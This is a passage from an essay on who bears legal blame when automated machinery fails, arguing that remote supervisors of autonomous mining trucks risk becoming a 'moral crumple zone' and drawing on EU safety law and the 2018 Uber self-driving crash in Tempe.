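The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having little control over it. Remote supervisors seem particularly vulnerable to this. Their commands are logged with a time and a name, which makes them easier to trace to one person than the decision to give a supervisor six trucks, which may have been made over several budgets and meetings. Supervisors are also often the last people who could have prevented an accident, and their job title implies that they were responsible for preventing it.

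The main reply is that employers' duties already prevent this. Under the 1989 directive, workers' obligations do not affect the principle of employer responsibility. Workers must take care only as far as possible, and in accordance with their training and instructions. The Machinery Regulation's penalties apply to manufacturers, importers, distributors and their representatives, so a supervisor cannot break it. After Wilpinjong, the regulator did not list the supervisor's failure to watch one dozer's pictures among the causes.

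This reply is convincing about compensation, because a supervisor is not liable under the product directive and an injured person will usually pursue a company or its insurer. It is less convincing about criminal law, because an employer's responsibility does not remove an employee's. A prosecutor can charge both, or only the employee.

In March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez was in the driver's seat, but her job resembled a remote supervisor's because she had to monitor the automation and intervene when necessary. In 2019, a prosecutor found no basis for holding Uber criminally liable. Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

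The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigated the crash, concluded that the probable cause was Vasquez's distraction by her mobile phone. It also criticised Uber's risk assessment, its oversight of the people monitoring its cars, and its lack of measures to keep them from becoming complacent. Vasquez was at fault, but she was the only one convicted, even though investigators had also found serious failures by the company.

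A prosecutor considering a charge against a remote supervisor should ask what another trained person would have done with the same screen, alerts and number of machines. In the mine example, almost anyone would have seen an empty road and started the truck, so punishing the supervisor would not make another accident less likely. But if the display had warned that the picture was six seconds old, and the mine had trained supervisors to wait for a fresh one, the supervisor would have a case to answer.
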